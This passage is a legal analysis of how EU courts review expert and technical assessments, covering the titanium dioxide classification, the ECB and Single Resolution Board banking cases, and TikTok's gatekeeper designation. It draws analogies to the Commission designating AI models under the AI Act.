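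On this view, the General Court could ask only whether the committee had objectively examined the factors it needed to choose a density. Ćapeta thought it had, because by the General Court's own account the committee knew about clumping and its effect on density, and still considered the standard value appropriate. In her view, the judges had merely replaced the committee's assessment with their own.

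Ćapeta had some sympathy for the complaint that the committee had never clearly explained why it kept the standard value, but an insufficient explanation did not prove that the committee had ignored a relevant fact (paragraph 100). A court could still annul the classification if the option chosen was "scientifically impossible" (paragraph 99).

That standard would be very easy for the Commission to meet. A company would have to prove a negative, as Kila points out, and few positions are impossible in a field with real uncertainty. Kila writes for Fieldfisher, a law firm that advises industry, and the article is clearly partial, but the objection is a good one. Under this standard, a court would uphold almost any Commission reading of an AI benchmark that was not a plain arithmetic mistake.

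Ćapeta also rejected the General Court's description of the Heinrich study as "decisive". The law required the committee to weigh all the evidence together, and she thought singling out one study conflicted with that approach.

### What the Court of Justice decided

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals, agreeing with part of Ćapeta's opinion but reaching the opposite result. It found that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review, because deciding whether the density value was appropriate required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). It still upheld the annulment, because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the Heinrich study.

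The Court of Justice used substitution of grounds, which lets it replace a wrong legal reason given by the General Court and uphold the result if that result is correct. Here the right reason was that an authority with a margin of discretion must be able to show judges that it "actually exercised" that discretion by considering all the relevant factors and circumstances (paragraph 107). Nothing in the committee's opinion allowed the General Court to conclude that the committee had considered clumping when it adopted the standard density (paragraph 121). Scientific uncertainty about clumping neither released the committee from that obligation nor prevented judges from checking whether it had been met (paragraph 123).

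The table compares how the three dealt with the density value.

| | General Court, 2022 | Advocate General, February 2025 | Court of Justice, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May judges decide which density was appropriate? | It did so, according to the Court of Justice | No | No |
| Had the committee taken clumping into account? | No | Yes, but it explained its choice poorly | Nothing in its opinion showed that it had |
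| Result | Classification annulled | Judgment set aside, case sent back | Annulment stands |

The Court of Justice and Advocate General Ćapeta agreed on the limits of the judges' role but disagreed about whether it was enough that the committee knew about clumping. Ćapeta thought it was, while the Court required the committee's opinion to show how it had dealt with the problem. After this judgment, an authority cannot safely rely in court on its experts' awareness of a difficulty unless they recorded what they did about it.

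The Court agreed with the General Court about the "decisive" study. Experts may give some evidence more weight than the rest, and calling one study decisive does not mean that they ignored the others. The Morrow calculation had also played a decisive role, because the committee had relied on it to accept the study (paragraph 95). The classification therefore depended on the study, which depended on the calculation, which in turn required a density value. Similarly, when the Commission designates a provider under the long list of criteria in Annex XIII, it cannot save a flawed central test just by pointing to other factors it considered, if those factors only played a supporting part.

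The Court did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic property", because the General Court had discussed it only for the sake of completeness. Ćapeta had favoured a broad meaning that covered hazards from a substance's form, physical state or use. The AI Act raises a loosely similar problem, since a model may match the most advanced models only when it has certain tools or uses a lot of computing power for each answer. But Annex XIII expressly mentions the tools a model can access, so it would be hard to argue that only its unaided abilities count.

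The classification of titanium dioxide took effect in stages from 2020 and continued to apply to the companies until the final judgment. Under the Court's statute, a General Court judgment annulling a regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. A designation is a decision about one AI model, not a regulation, so a provider that won in the General Court would not face this delay.

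### Choosing a view and overlooking a factor

Under the Court's approach, experts may choose among defensible scientific views, and judges may not correct the choice. But the experts must consider everything relevant before they choose. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025) calls this a "negative review", in which judges can identify an error in a technical assessment but cannot determine the correct technical outcome.

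Not every omission invalidates a decision. Altius reads the judgment as being about elements that could have altered the overall assessment and made the decision implausible. A company therefore has to show that the factor was relevant, that it could have changed an assessment on which the decision depended, and that nothing in the authority's reasoning shows that anyone considered it. Clumping met all three conditions. A misprint in the rats' average weight presumably would not meet them unless the weight affected the calculation.

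In the Leonardo supercomputer case, everyone agreed on the correct benchmark figure, so the judges could redo the calculation and see that Lenovo still lost. In the titanium dioxide case, however, the right density was itself the scientific question. The judges could not choose a value, so they could not tell whether the study would still have been reliable with a better one. An authority may therefore be worse off with an omission that judges cannot correct than with a clear error that did not change the result.

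The test is also easier for a company to meet than the implausibility test, which the General Court restated in *Fincantieri* two months later. A company can rely mainly on the experts' own opinion to show that they overlooked something, as Intel relied on the Commission's figures. In *Crédit lyonnais*, a banking case, the Court of Justice had already objected to judges replacing an authority's assessment with their own.

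### Whether the distinction holds

In *Out of balance*, Weimer and Morvillo argue that the General Court's titanium dioxide judgment went too far. They see it as part of a trend since *Pfizer* and want the EU courts, which they say are not a "super-expert", to return to a more deferential approach. After the final ruling, the campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, called the outcome a victory for industrial lobbies, which it accused of refusing to give the authorities adequate information about the nano-sized forms of the substance. Mayer Brown (2025), which represented many of the companies, called the ruling a landmark victory.

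The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux supports the annulment but not the Court of Justice's explanation of it. He argues that nobody can fault experts for overlooking clumping without first deciding that clumping matters, which is itself a scientific assessment. In his view, the Court made a limited scientific assessment while denying that it had done so, and its review differed from the General Court's only in emphasis.

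Bailleux also thinks that the Court of Justice misdescribed the judgment it corrected. He reads the General Court as saying only that the committee could not presume the standard density, given that the particles clump, and not as deciding which density was right. The Court of Justice said nearly the same thing on appeal. He attributes these fine distinctions to the Court's reluctance to review manifest errors of assessment in earnest. In his view, it prefers to say that experts failed to use their discretion, which sounds like a fault of method, rather than that they used it badly.

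The General Court's press release gives him some support. It says that the committee "did not take into account all the relevant factors", almost the same words that the Court of Justice used against the committee three years later. But it also says that the committee's value was "always higher" than the density of the clumps and calls the result implausible, which comes closer to a ruling on the value itself. Both courts could therefore find support for their reading in the judgment.

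Bailleux argues that judges should use the power they already claim. They would treat an error as manifest if it defied logic or departed from mainstream scientific opinion, and leave the choice to the experts where scientists genuinely disagree. Titanium dioxide was an easy case on this test. It was settled that the clumps take up more room, and widely accepted that lung overload affects the reliability of such a study, so a judge needed no scientific training to see the gap.

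He is probably right that the line is thin when the judges draw it, but it matters more afterwards. If a court holds that an authority used the wrong density, the authority cannot use that density again, but if the court holds that it overlooked clumping, the authority can study clumping, explain why the standard value is still the best available and adopt the same classification. The Court's approach leaves the scientific assessment to scientists but makes the company's victory less secure.

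Bailleux's test would also be harder to apply to AI than to titanium dioxide, where toxicologists had a standard calculation and decades of work on lung overload in rats. The study of AI capabilities is young, its methods change every few months, and on many questions there may be no mainstream opinion for the Commission to depart from. Judges who applied the test might find genuine controversy on nearly every question and defer to the Commission more often than Bailleux intends. The relevant-factors test works better in such a field, because people can agree that a problem exists long before they agree on how to correct for it.

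Suppose the Commission designates a model mainly because it scored 82 percent on a programming benchmark, close to the leading model's 84. The questions had been online for a year before the provider trained its model, so the model may have memorized some of the answers, a familiar problem that researchers call contamination. If the Commission never mentions this in its decision, the provider can argue that it overlooked a relevant factor. The provider does not have to prove what the true score would have been, but it does have to show that contamination could have changed the comparison. That is not obvious, since the leading model may have seen the same questions. If the Commission had instead tested both models on newly written questions, or explained why it thought the distortion was small, the provider would be disputing a scientific choice and would have to show that the choice was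 implausible. The provider would also be in an awkward position if it had refused to tell the AI Office what was in its training data.

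## Confidential comparisons and the limits on judges in banking cases

Two years before the titanium dioxide ruling, in a dispute about French savings accounts, the Court of Justice corrected the General Court for substituting its own assessment for the authority's. In a second banking case, an authority had ranked a bank against its competitors, whose figures were secret. Lenovo faced the same problem when it could not see the winning bid for Leonardo.

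### Savings accounts and the leverage ratio

Banks pay for most of their loans and investments with other people's money, including their customers' deposits. The leverage ratio shows how much of their own capital stands behind it all:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposures

Exposures are roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or guaranteed. If the ratio is low and many customers want their money back at once, the bank may have to sell assets quickly and at a loss, which supervisors call a fire sale.

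French law requires banks that offer regulated savings accounts, such as the Livret A, to transfer part of these deposits to the Caisse des dépôts et consignations (CDC), a public institution that invests in projects of general interest. The bank's resulting claim on the CDC counts as an exposure, although it is very safe. EU law provided that supervisors "may permit" a bank to exclude such claims from the leverage ratio if the claims met three conditions.

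In an invented example, a bank has €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of exposures, of which €20 billion are claims on the CDC. With every exposure counted, its ratio is 4 percent. If the bank may leave out all the CDC claims, the ratio rises to 4 ÷ 80, or 5 percent. If it may leave out only 66 percent of them, the ratio is 4 ÷ 86.8, or about 4.6 percent.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), the Crédit agricole group asked its supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), in 2015 for permission to leave out its claims on the CDC. The ECB refused, the General Court annulled the refusal in July 2018, and the group applied again 13 days later. In May 2019 the ECB let the group leave out all of these claims, except those of one subsidiary, Crédit lyonnais, which could leave out only 66 percent.

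The ECB accepted that all three conditions were met, but thought it could still refuse. It looked at the creditworthiness of the French state, the risk of fire sales, and how much of the bank's business consisted of claims on the CDC. Its main worry about Crédit lyonnais was that savers could withdraw their money immediately, whereas the CDC would repay the bank only some days later. The ECB used a scenario, based on a real episode, in which savers withdrew 10 to 30 percent of guaranteed deposits in less than five days. At 30 percent, Crédit lyonnais would have to find €5.4 billion. The bank's claims on the CDC were also large and growing, and it was not part of the arrangement under which the group's members guaranteed each other's debts.

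### How the General Court went too far

The General Court annulled the decision for the remaining 34 percent in April 2021. It thought the ECB had paid too little attention to the accounts' unusual features. Savers regard them as a safe place for money in a crisis, the French state doubly guarantees them, and the bank cannot invest the transferred deposits in anything risky. The court therefore thought that ease of withdrawal was not enough to show a risk of fire sales, and that the real episode the ECB relied on involved deposits too different to prove anything.

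The Court of Justice reversed the judgment in May 2023, although the General Court had described the limits of its role correctly and appeared to have carried out ordinary judicial review. The Court of Justice applied the *Tetra Laval* test and found that the General Court had not shown any of the ECB's facts to be wrong, unreliable or inconsistent. Nor had it shown that anything relevant was missing, because the ECB had considered the features that made the accounts safe (paragraphs 67 to 70). The only remaining objection was that the evidence could not support the ECB's conclusion. The General Court had reached that view by weighing the same factors differently than the ECB had, "without establishing that that assessment was manifestly incorrect" (paragraph 71). It had therefore substituted its own assessment for the ECB's.

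In practice, a judge may find that the authority got a fact wrong or never considered it, but may not annul a decision merely because the judge would have given the fact more weight. Suppose the Commission and a provider agree on every test score. The provider's model is level with the leaders in mathematics, slightly behind in programming and well behind in biology, and the Commission concludes that it matches the leaders overall. Judges who would have given biology more weight would have to uphold the finding unless the provider showed that the Commission's weighting was implausible.

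The written record made a large difference. According to the General Court, the ECB's decision had never mentioned that the accounts were a "safe investment". But the Court of Justice was satisfied because the ECB had dealt with the features behind that label. These included the double guarantee, which the ECB discussed in an annex answering the group's comments on the draft decision. The committee in the titanium dioxide case had left no comparable record about clumping. A provider therefore faces an awkward choice about whether to raise a specific objection before a designation. If it does, the Commission has to deal with the objection, but a good answer will make the designation harder to attack.

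### A scenario that was not implausible

The Court of Justice then decided the case itself and ruled against Crédit lyonnais. The bank had evidence that deposits in some of these accounts tended to grow during past crises. The Court accepted this but held that a general tendency did not make a run on one particular bank "wholly implausible" (paragraph 96), since savers might move their money to a safer one. The ECB was assessing a future risk, so it did not have to point to a past event with the same characteristics.

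The bank also relied on a change in the law that let banks leave such claims out without asking for permission. The change took effect in 2021, two years after the decision, so the Court disregarded it. If the Commission raised the compute threshold after designating a provider's model, the Court would probably disregard that change too.

The ECB had even taken into account the small risk that France would default, noting that the country's credit rating was not the highest possible. The Court left it to the ECB to decide whether such a low risk should count (paragraph 122). The courts have continued to defer to the ECB. MLex's *Deutsche Bank, Bausparkasse lose EU appeal over ECB treatment of payment commitments* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed two German banks' appeals over capital deductions and found that the ECB had acted proportionately and within its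 mandate.

Courts should not extend all of this deference to the AI Act. Crédit lyonnais wanted an exemption that the ECB "may" grant, and the ECB had to consider a crisis that might never happen. A finding that a finished model matches the most advanced ones concerns the present, and the Commission can test it. Showing that a match is "not implausible", as a bank run might be, should not be enough. *Tetra Laval* also involved a forecast, but the judges there were much stricter. This was probably because the Commission had to show that harm was coming before it could block the merger, while the ECB only had to decide how much caution a small risk deserved.

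### A levy that depends on other banks

The Single Resolution Board is the EU authority that deals with failing banks. It manages a crisis fund, and the banks pay for the fund through a yearly levy. The General Court of the European Union's *Hypo Vorarlberg Bank AG v Single Resolution Board* (2025) sets out the calculation at paragraphs 14 to 17:

1. The Board gives each bank a basic contribution, according to its share of all the banks' liabilities. Own funds and covered deposits do not count.
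2. It compares the banks on a series of risk indicators. For each indicator it sorts them into groups called bins, and all the banks in a bin get the same score.
3. It combines a bank's scores into a multiplier.
4. It multiplies the basic contribution by the multiplier, and divides the year's target amount among the banks in proportion to the results.

If *T* is the target amount, *b* a bank's basic contribution and *m* its multiplier, then:

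levy = *T* × (*b* × *m*) ÷ (the sum of *b* × *m* for all banks)

Because of the sum at the end, a bank's levy can change when the bank itself has not. Take three banks with equal basic contributions, multipliers of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, and a target of €330 million. They pay €80 million, €100 million and €150 million. If the riskiest bank improves and its multiplier falls to 1.0, the safest bank's levy rises to about €94 million. (These numbers are invented, and the real calculation is more complicated. For 2016, the Board based 60 percent of the levy on a comparison with banks in the same country and 40 percent on a comparison across the banking union.)

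The bins can also produce odd results. The Board starts with the lowest values and, in principle, puts the same number of banks in each bin. Suppose nine banks have risk values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and a tenth has 105. With five bins of two, the bank at 9 shares the riskiest bin with the bank at 105, although its value is below the average of 15 and close to that of the bank at 8, which is one bin lower.

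In *Norddeutsche Landesbank* (2024), a German bank complained about this to the General Court of the European Union. The judges admitted that it could happen (paragraphs 107 and 108) but did not consider it a manifest error, because binning is a recognised way of dealing with extreme values, the bank would usually be in other bins for other indicators, and the multiplier could only range from 0.8 to 1.5. The bank suggested better methods, such as narrower bins. The judges replied that they did not have to decide whether the method used was the best possible (paragraph 124).

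A provider that proposed better benchmarks could expect the same reply. But in the banking cases, the Commission had set out the binning method in a regulation, after a technical study, before the Board applied it. No such regulation exists for comparing AI models, so the Commission would have to defend both its method and its result in the same case.

### What Landesbank Baden-Württemberg could not check

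Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, another German bank, challenged its 2017 levy. It knew its own figures, but it could not tell where each bin began and ended, and the other banks' figures were business secrets. It therefore could not check the calculation.

The General Court annulled the levy decision in 2020. It held that the decision contained hardly any information about the calculation and that the annex was not enough to verify the amount. It also declared parts of the Commission's regulation unlawful, because it thought the method itself made it impossible to give adequate reasons. Both the Commission and the Board appealed.

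The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice took a middle course in *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), according to the Court's press release. An authority that orders a company to pay money does not always have to give the company everything it would need to recalculate the sum. The authority must also protect competitors' business secrets, but it cannot interpret secrecy so widely that the duty to give reasons loses its essence.

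The Court held that the Board had to give the bank the method of calculation and enough information to understand, in essence, how the Board had taken the bank's situation into account relative to that of all the other banks. The Board could disclose the limits of each bin and the related indicators without revealing any individual bank's secrets. It could also disclose the data for the later steps in collective, anonymised form.

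The Court admitted that a bank could not detect every mistake in how the data were collected and aggregated. The bank could still check that the Board had used the figures the bank supplied, notice values that made no sense to anyone who knew the sector, and decide whether a lawsuit was worthwhile. It would have to rely on the judges to check the rest. The Court said in paragraph 146 that the EU courts may ask the Board for the data behind a disputed calculation and keep them confidential where necessary (reproduced in EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Joined Cases C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P / Judgment*, 2021).

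The Court still annulled the levy decision, because neither the annex nor the Board's website had given the bin limits. It kept the decision's effects in place for up to six months so that the Board could adopt a new one.

### Giving the real reasons

The Single Resolution Board was less successful in defending its levies for 2021. In December 2023 the General Court annulled them for several French and German banks, including Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, because the Board had not given adequate reasons (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Calculation of the 2021 ex ante contributions to the Single Resolution Fund*, 2023). The Board pointed out that the judges had found nothing wrong with the substance.

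The Norddeutsche Landesbank case, which concerned the same levies, shows what was missing. The Board's decision presented the year's target amount as the result of a formula:

€6.689 trillion of covered deposits × 1.35% ÷ 8 = about €11.3 billion

At the hearing, the Board described a different calculation. It had forecast deposits of about €7.5 trillion for the end of 2023, taken 1 percent of that (€75 billion), subtracted the €42 billion already in the fund, and divided the remaining €33 billion by the three years left. It chose the figure of 1.35 percent afterwards, so that the formula would produce the amount it had already calculated (paragraph 165). The General Court annulled the levy because neither the banks nor the judges could identify the real reasons from the decision. The court had raised the problem itself, as EU judges may do when reasons are inadequate.

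The Commission could easily do something similar in good faith. Its experts might study a model for weeks, become convinced that it ranks with the leading models, and only then choose benchmark weights that reflect this view. If the designation presented the weights as the basis for the finding, and an official gave a different explanation at the hearing, the court could annul the designation even if the experts were right.

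Better reasons help companies check a decision, even if they don't always help them win. For the 2016 levy, the Board first disclosed in a replacement decision of December 2022 that it had expected the fund to need €56 billion in the end. Hypo Vorarlberg, an Austrian bank, could then check for the first time whether the levy exceeded a legal cap of 12.5 percent of that amount per year. The year's target of €7.008 billion was just over the cap of €7 billion. The bank lost this argument in April 2025, nine years after the Board's first decision on the levy, because the cap applied to what the banks actually had to pay, which was €6.42 billion.

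### When the comparators are AI models

A finding of frontier capability resembles the levy because it depends on how others perform. If the courts applied the *Landesbank* rule to it, the provider's position might look like this:

| Information | In the levy cases | In a dispute about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The steps and indicators | The benchmarks, the test conditions, any weights, and how close counts as a match |
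| The company's own position | Its data and its bin for each indicator | Its model's results and where they place it |
| The comparison group | Bin limits and combined data | Which models or how many, and the range of their results |
| Competitors' individual data | Secret, though judges may ask for them | Unpublished results and training details, probably on the same terms |

If the Commission used a cut-off to decide how close counts as a match, the provider would have a very strong claim to see it. A cut-off for models works like a bin limit for banks, and the Board lost because it had not disclosed its bin limits. The Commission might also want to withhold the test questions so that nobody can train a model on them. The levy cases do not deal with this kind of secret, which belongs to the examiner and not to a competitor.

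Anonymising the data would be much harder than it is for banks, because very few companies have frontier models. Suppose the Commission compares a provider's model with two others and discloses only that the other two scored 81 on average. If one of them has a published score of 84, anyone can work out that the other scored 78. The Board now alters the bin limits in its national comparisons by random amounts to protect individual banks, but randomly changing model scores by two or three points could hide the gap on which a "match" depends.

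*Landesbank* does not settle what happens when no anonymised version of the data is both safe and informative. The Commission could argue that secrecy must prevail, while the provider could argue that the Commission's reasons have lost their essence. Showing the data to outside experts would be a sensible compromise. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 already provides for this in proceedings for fines, but not for designations.

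Confidentiality will often not be a problem, because many model scores are public. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and independent evaluators publish their own. There is no real equivalent for banks' risk data. If the Commission relies on published scores, it has no secret to protect and should name the models, the scores and the sources. Even if it tests a rival's model itself, the rival can hardly call the result a business secret when any paying customer could run the same test. Real secrets are more likely in results for unreleased versions, tests of models without their safeguards, and the training details that providers give the AI Office.

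Every bank in the scheme owed a levy, and the comparison affected only the amount. A comparison between AI models can decide whether the extra duties apply at all, so a provider could reasonably argue that it should get fuller reasons than a bank does.

If some of the evidence stays secret, the General Court could ask for the rival's results and check that the Commission had copied them correctly, used the same test conditions for both models and done the arithmetic correctly. But *Crédit lyonnais* would still apply to evidence the judges saw in private. If the rival had scored 84 and the provider's model 79, the judges could not decide for themselves that a five-point gap was too large, and the provider, not knowing the rival's score, could not give them evidence that the Commission's view was implausible.

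## Gatekeeper designations of TikTok and Meta

The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must show otherwise, a burden the banks did not face. The EU legislature had already used such a presumption in the Digital Markets Act of 2022 (DMA), which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest digital platforms. Article 52 of the AI Act reads so much like the DMA's rebuttal clause that whoever drafted it probably consulted the DMA. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, both challenged their designations as gatekeepers. ByteDance lost in 2024 and appealed. Meta sued over two services, Messenger and Marketplace, and won on Marketplace in June 2026.

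### How the Digital Markets Act finds a gatekeeper

In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the General Court of the European Union explained the system for designating gatekeepers at paragraphs 23 to 27. A gatekeeper must meet three qualitative requirements. The legislature also set numerical thresholds at which the law presumes that a company meets them, so that the Commission does not have to argue each one from scratch.

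| Requirement | Threshold for the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A core platform service (such as a social network or a browser) that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
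| An entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company above the thresholds must notify the Commission, and can try to rebut the presumptions in the same filing. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. It can reject the arguments and designate the company, or open a market investigation to examine them further.

The rebuttal clauses of the two laws compare as follows:

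| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the arguments | With the notification | With the notification |
| Quality of the arguments | "Sufficiently substantiated" | "Sufficiently substantiated" |
| What they must show | That the service, "exceptionally", does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which it operates | That the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics |
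| Ground for rejection | The arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question | The arguments lack substantiation and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risks |
| Intermediate stage | Market investigation | None |
| Deadline for the Commission | 45 working days | None |

The AI Act does not use the word "manifestly". Whether this helps providers depends partly on how the courts have interpreted the word in TikTok's case.

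### TikTok's arguments

ByteDance accepted that it passed the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the required number. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but its worldwide value was above €75 billion, and either is enough. It argued that the numbers gave the wrong impression:

- Its value came mainly from its business in China.
- Unlike Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services to hold on to users.
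- Most TikTok users also used other social networks, a habit called multi-homing, so businesses could reach them elsewhere.
- TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram and earned less from advertising.
- Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, so its position was not entrenched.

The Commission rejected all of ByteDance's arguments on 5 September 2023 without a market investigation, and the General Court agreed with the result. ByteDance had called itself a challenger to the real gatekeepers. The judges thought this was true in 2018, when the current version of TikTok arrived in the EU. But they thought a challenger can become a gatekeeper, and that TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years.

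ByteDance's best evidence appeared to be the figures on multi-homing, the use of more than one platform. About 77 percent of TikTok's users also used Facebook, but only 38 percent of Facebook's users also used TikTok. ByteDance thought this asymmetry showed that TikTok had no power to lock people in. The judges attributed it to Facebook already having a large user base when TikTok arrived.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Both percentages count the same group, the people who use both services. That group is 77 percent of TikTok's 125 million users, or about 96 million people. If those 96 million make up 38 percent of Facebook's users, Facebook has about 253 million, roughly twice as many as TikTok. The difference between the two percentages therefore reflects little more than Facebook's larger size.

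ByteDance's data also left out how much time people spent on each platform. Someone who opens Facebook once a week and TikTok every evening counts as a multi-homer, but a business trying to reach that person may still need TikTok.

### Burden and standard of proof

The company bears the burden of proof under the DMA. ByteDance argued that mere doubts, or evidence convincing at first sight, should be enough for a market investigation. The General Court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" to set a higher standard, under which a company must undermine the presumptions "with a high degree of plausibility" (paragraph 71).

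ByteDance also complained that the Commission had demanded "convincing" evidence. The judges agreed that the Commission could not require proof that conclusively refuted a presumption. But the word "convincing" appeared only once, and after looking at how the Commission had treated the evidence, they found that it had applied the right standard.

The judgment favours companies on two points. ByteDance did not have to express its arguments in figures, as long as they related directly to one of the presumptions. The judges also would not read the DMA so narrowly that a presumption became impossible to rebut. They noted at paragraph 50 that no company above the threshold could rebut the third presumption if the only admissible evidence were the number of years it had been above it.

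An AI provider could use the same reasoning against the literal reading of Article 52(2), under which the compute presumption would be irrebuttable. This reasoning supports the Commission's view that a provider can contest whether its model has the capability.

The court added that a company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption (paragraph 142). ByteDance still had to describe its own services and how they fitted together, because it was best placed to do so. An AI provider could likewise expect to have to explain its own model in detail, but would have a good excuse for not testing rivals' models that it cannot access.

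The judges asked whether the Commission had made an error. They did not use the limited-review formula from *Fincantieri* or first grant the Commission a margin of discretion for complex assessments. ByteDance still lost on every plea, mostly because it had not produced the evidence it needed. A presumption can therefore protect a decision about as well as deference does, even under close review.

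### Evidence that came too late

In court, ByteDance offered a new comparison, in which TikTok's users made up only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit. It pointed out that the Commission had not designated Microsoft's browser Edge or its search engine Bing, which had similar figures. Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Google's Chrome, while Bing accounted for 3.6 percent of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search.

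The General Court refused to consider the new comparison because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. The court's task was to decide whether the Commission had wrongly assessed the arguments it received, not whether better arguments might have worked (paragraph 232). The only exception is for points of law or fact in the decision on which the company had no chance to comment beforehand.

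In competition and state aid cases, companies can put new evidence before the judges. The General Court declined to extend that practice to the DMA, where the Commission must designate gatekeepers quickly and the legislature has laid down strict rules for rebuttal. (The new comparison had another weakness. It included video platforms such as YouTube, which the DMA treats as a different type of service.)

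It is uncertain whether the courts would apply this rule to the AI Act. Article 52(2) also requires the provider to submit its arguments with the notification, which favours the Commission. But the AI Act gives the Commission no deadline for its answer, so the need for speed is a weaker reason to exclude evidence.

The rule would also be harsher on AI providers than on ByteDance. TikTok had existed for years when ByteDance notified it, whereas an AI provider that notifies before training has forecasts but no test results. If the finished model turned out weaker than expected, a strict reading of the rule would exclude the test results that showed this. Such a provider should send the results to the Commission as soon as it has them and ask it to add them to the file, so that the provider can at least argue in court that the Commission had them before it decided.

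A competitor also challenged the Edge decision. Opera, a rival browser maker, sued to have Edge designated as a gatekeeper and lost in September 2026, according to *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (InfoEUROPA, 2026) lists the issues in the case, including the presumption, the market investigation and whether the decision concerned Opera individually. A third party normally has to show individual concern before it can sue. If the Commission accepted an AI provider's arguments and left its model out of the systemic-risk class, a competitor that had to bear the extra duties might bring a similar challenge.

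### Errors that made no difference

The Commission made several mistakes in TikTok's case, and none of them led to annulment.

| Mistake | Why the designation survived |
|---|---|
| The Commission dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant | Low turnover could not rebut the presumption alone, and the company's other arguments on that requirement failed |
| It dismissed evidence about advertising as irrelevant | It had also found the evidence too weak, and it was right about that |
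| It found that ByteDance had an ecosystem without hearing the company on the point | Its other reasons worked even if ByteDance had no ecosystem |
| It did not specifically hear the company on how intensively people use TikTok | This was only an additional reason, introduced with "moreover" |

For errors of substance, the court asked whether the mistake could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. The Commission can protect its decisions by giving alternative grounds. In the advertising example, it had in effect called the evidence irrelevant and in any event insufficient, so the second ground remained when the first failed. A designation of an AI model will probably contain many findings of this kind.

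Such drafting works only if the second ground is sufficient by itself to support the decision. In the titanium dioxide case, each step depended on the one before, so a single omission invalidated the conclusion. In ByteDance's case, the Commission had several reasons that each led to the same result. A provider contesting a designation needs either to refute all of the Commission's reasons or to show that they depend on one another, so that refuting one is enough.

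### What ByteDance had a right to comment on

The DMA's article on hearings does not mention designations in which the Commission rejects a company's rebuttal. The General Court held that ByteDance still had a right to be heard under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 has a similar gap for designations of AI models, but after this judgment the Commission could hardly argue that the gap deprives a provider of a hearing.

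The hearing can be short. ByteDance met the Commission at least four times before notifying. The Commission then sent its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, received ByteDance's reply on 2 August and held another meeting on 17 August. A company with only a week to answer would struggle to commission new research, so it would need most of its evidence ready in advance.

The right covers the facts and law on which the Commission bases its decision, but not the final position it intends to take. The Commission breached it by finding that ByteDance had its own ecosystem, including the video-editing app CapCut, without first telling the company. The two had discussed what the lack of an ecosystem would mean, but not the Commission's view that one existed.

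A company whose right to be heard was breached does not need to prove that the decision would have been different, only that this possibility "cannot be totally ruled out" because the company could have defended itself better (paragraph 355). This standard is much lower than the one for rebutting the presumptions, but ByteDance still did not meet it. When the judges asked what it would have said about how intensively people use TikTok, it referred to advertisers' spending instead. It also argued that watching videos did not count as using a social network, which contradicts the DMA's definition.

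The Commission had taken its information about time spent on TikTok from two online articles, cited in footnotes. If it designated an AI model based partly on benchmark results it found online and never mentioned to the provider, the provider should be ready to tell the court exactly what it would have answered. For example, it could show that the tester used a different version of the model and explain why the correct score might have changed the comparison.

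### Interim relief and a faster judgment

ByteDance also asked the General Court to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Wolters Kluwer's *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court* summarises ByteDance's complaints: the designation would weaken the company as a challenger, it was based on the company's worldwide value instead of its European revenue, and other companies had been able to argue their case in a market investigation. The court's president refused in February 2024. ByteDance feared that the DMA's reporting duties would expose secrets about how TikTok profiles its users, but he held that the company had shown neither a real risk of disclosure nor serious and irreparable harm.

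Disclosure of secrets is probably still the most promising argument for an AI provider. Most of the AI Act's extra duties require only money and staff time, and judges rarely regard financial loss as irreparable.

ByteDance had more success with a request for an expedited procedure, for which it dropped some of its arguments and shortened the rest. The General Court gave judgment in July 2024, eight months after the request. Meta, which was designated on the same day as ByteDance, waited until June 2026 for a ruling on its designation. An AI provider has more reason than either company to consider an expedited procedure, because frontier AI advances so quickly.

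### The appeal and Advocate General Biondi's opinion

The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal on 12 May 2026. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that the company's lawyer again relied on multi-homing, telling the judges that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also use several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance warned that a law meant for entrenched companies was also catching their challengers, and the Commission answered that TikTok's explosive growth was the very reason to apply it.

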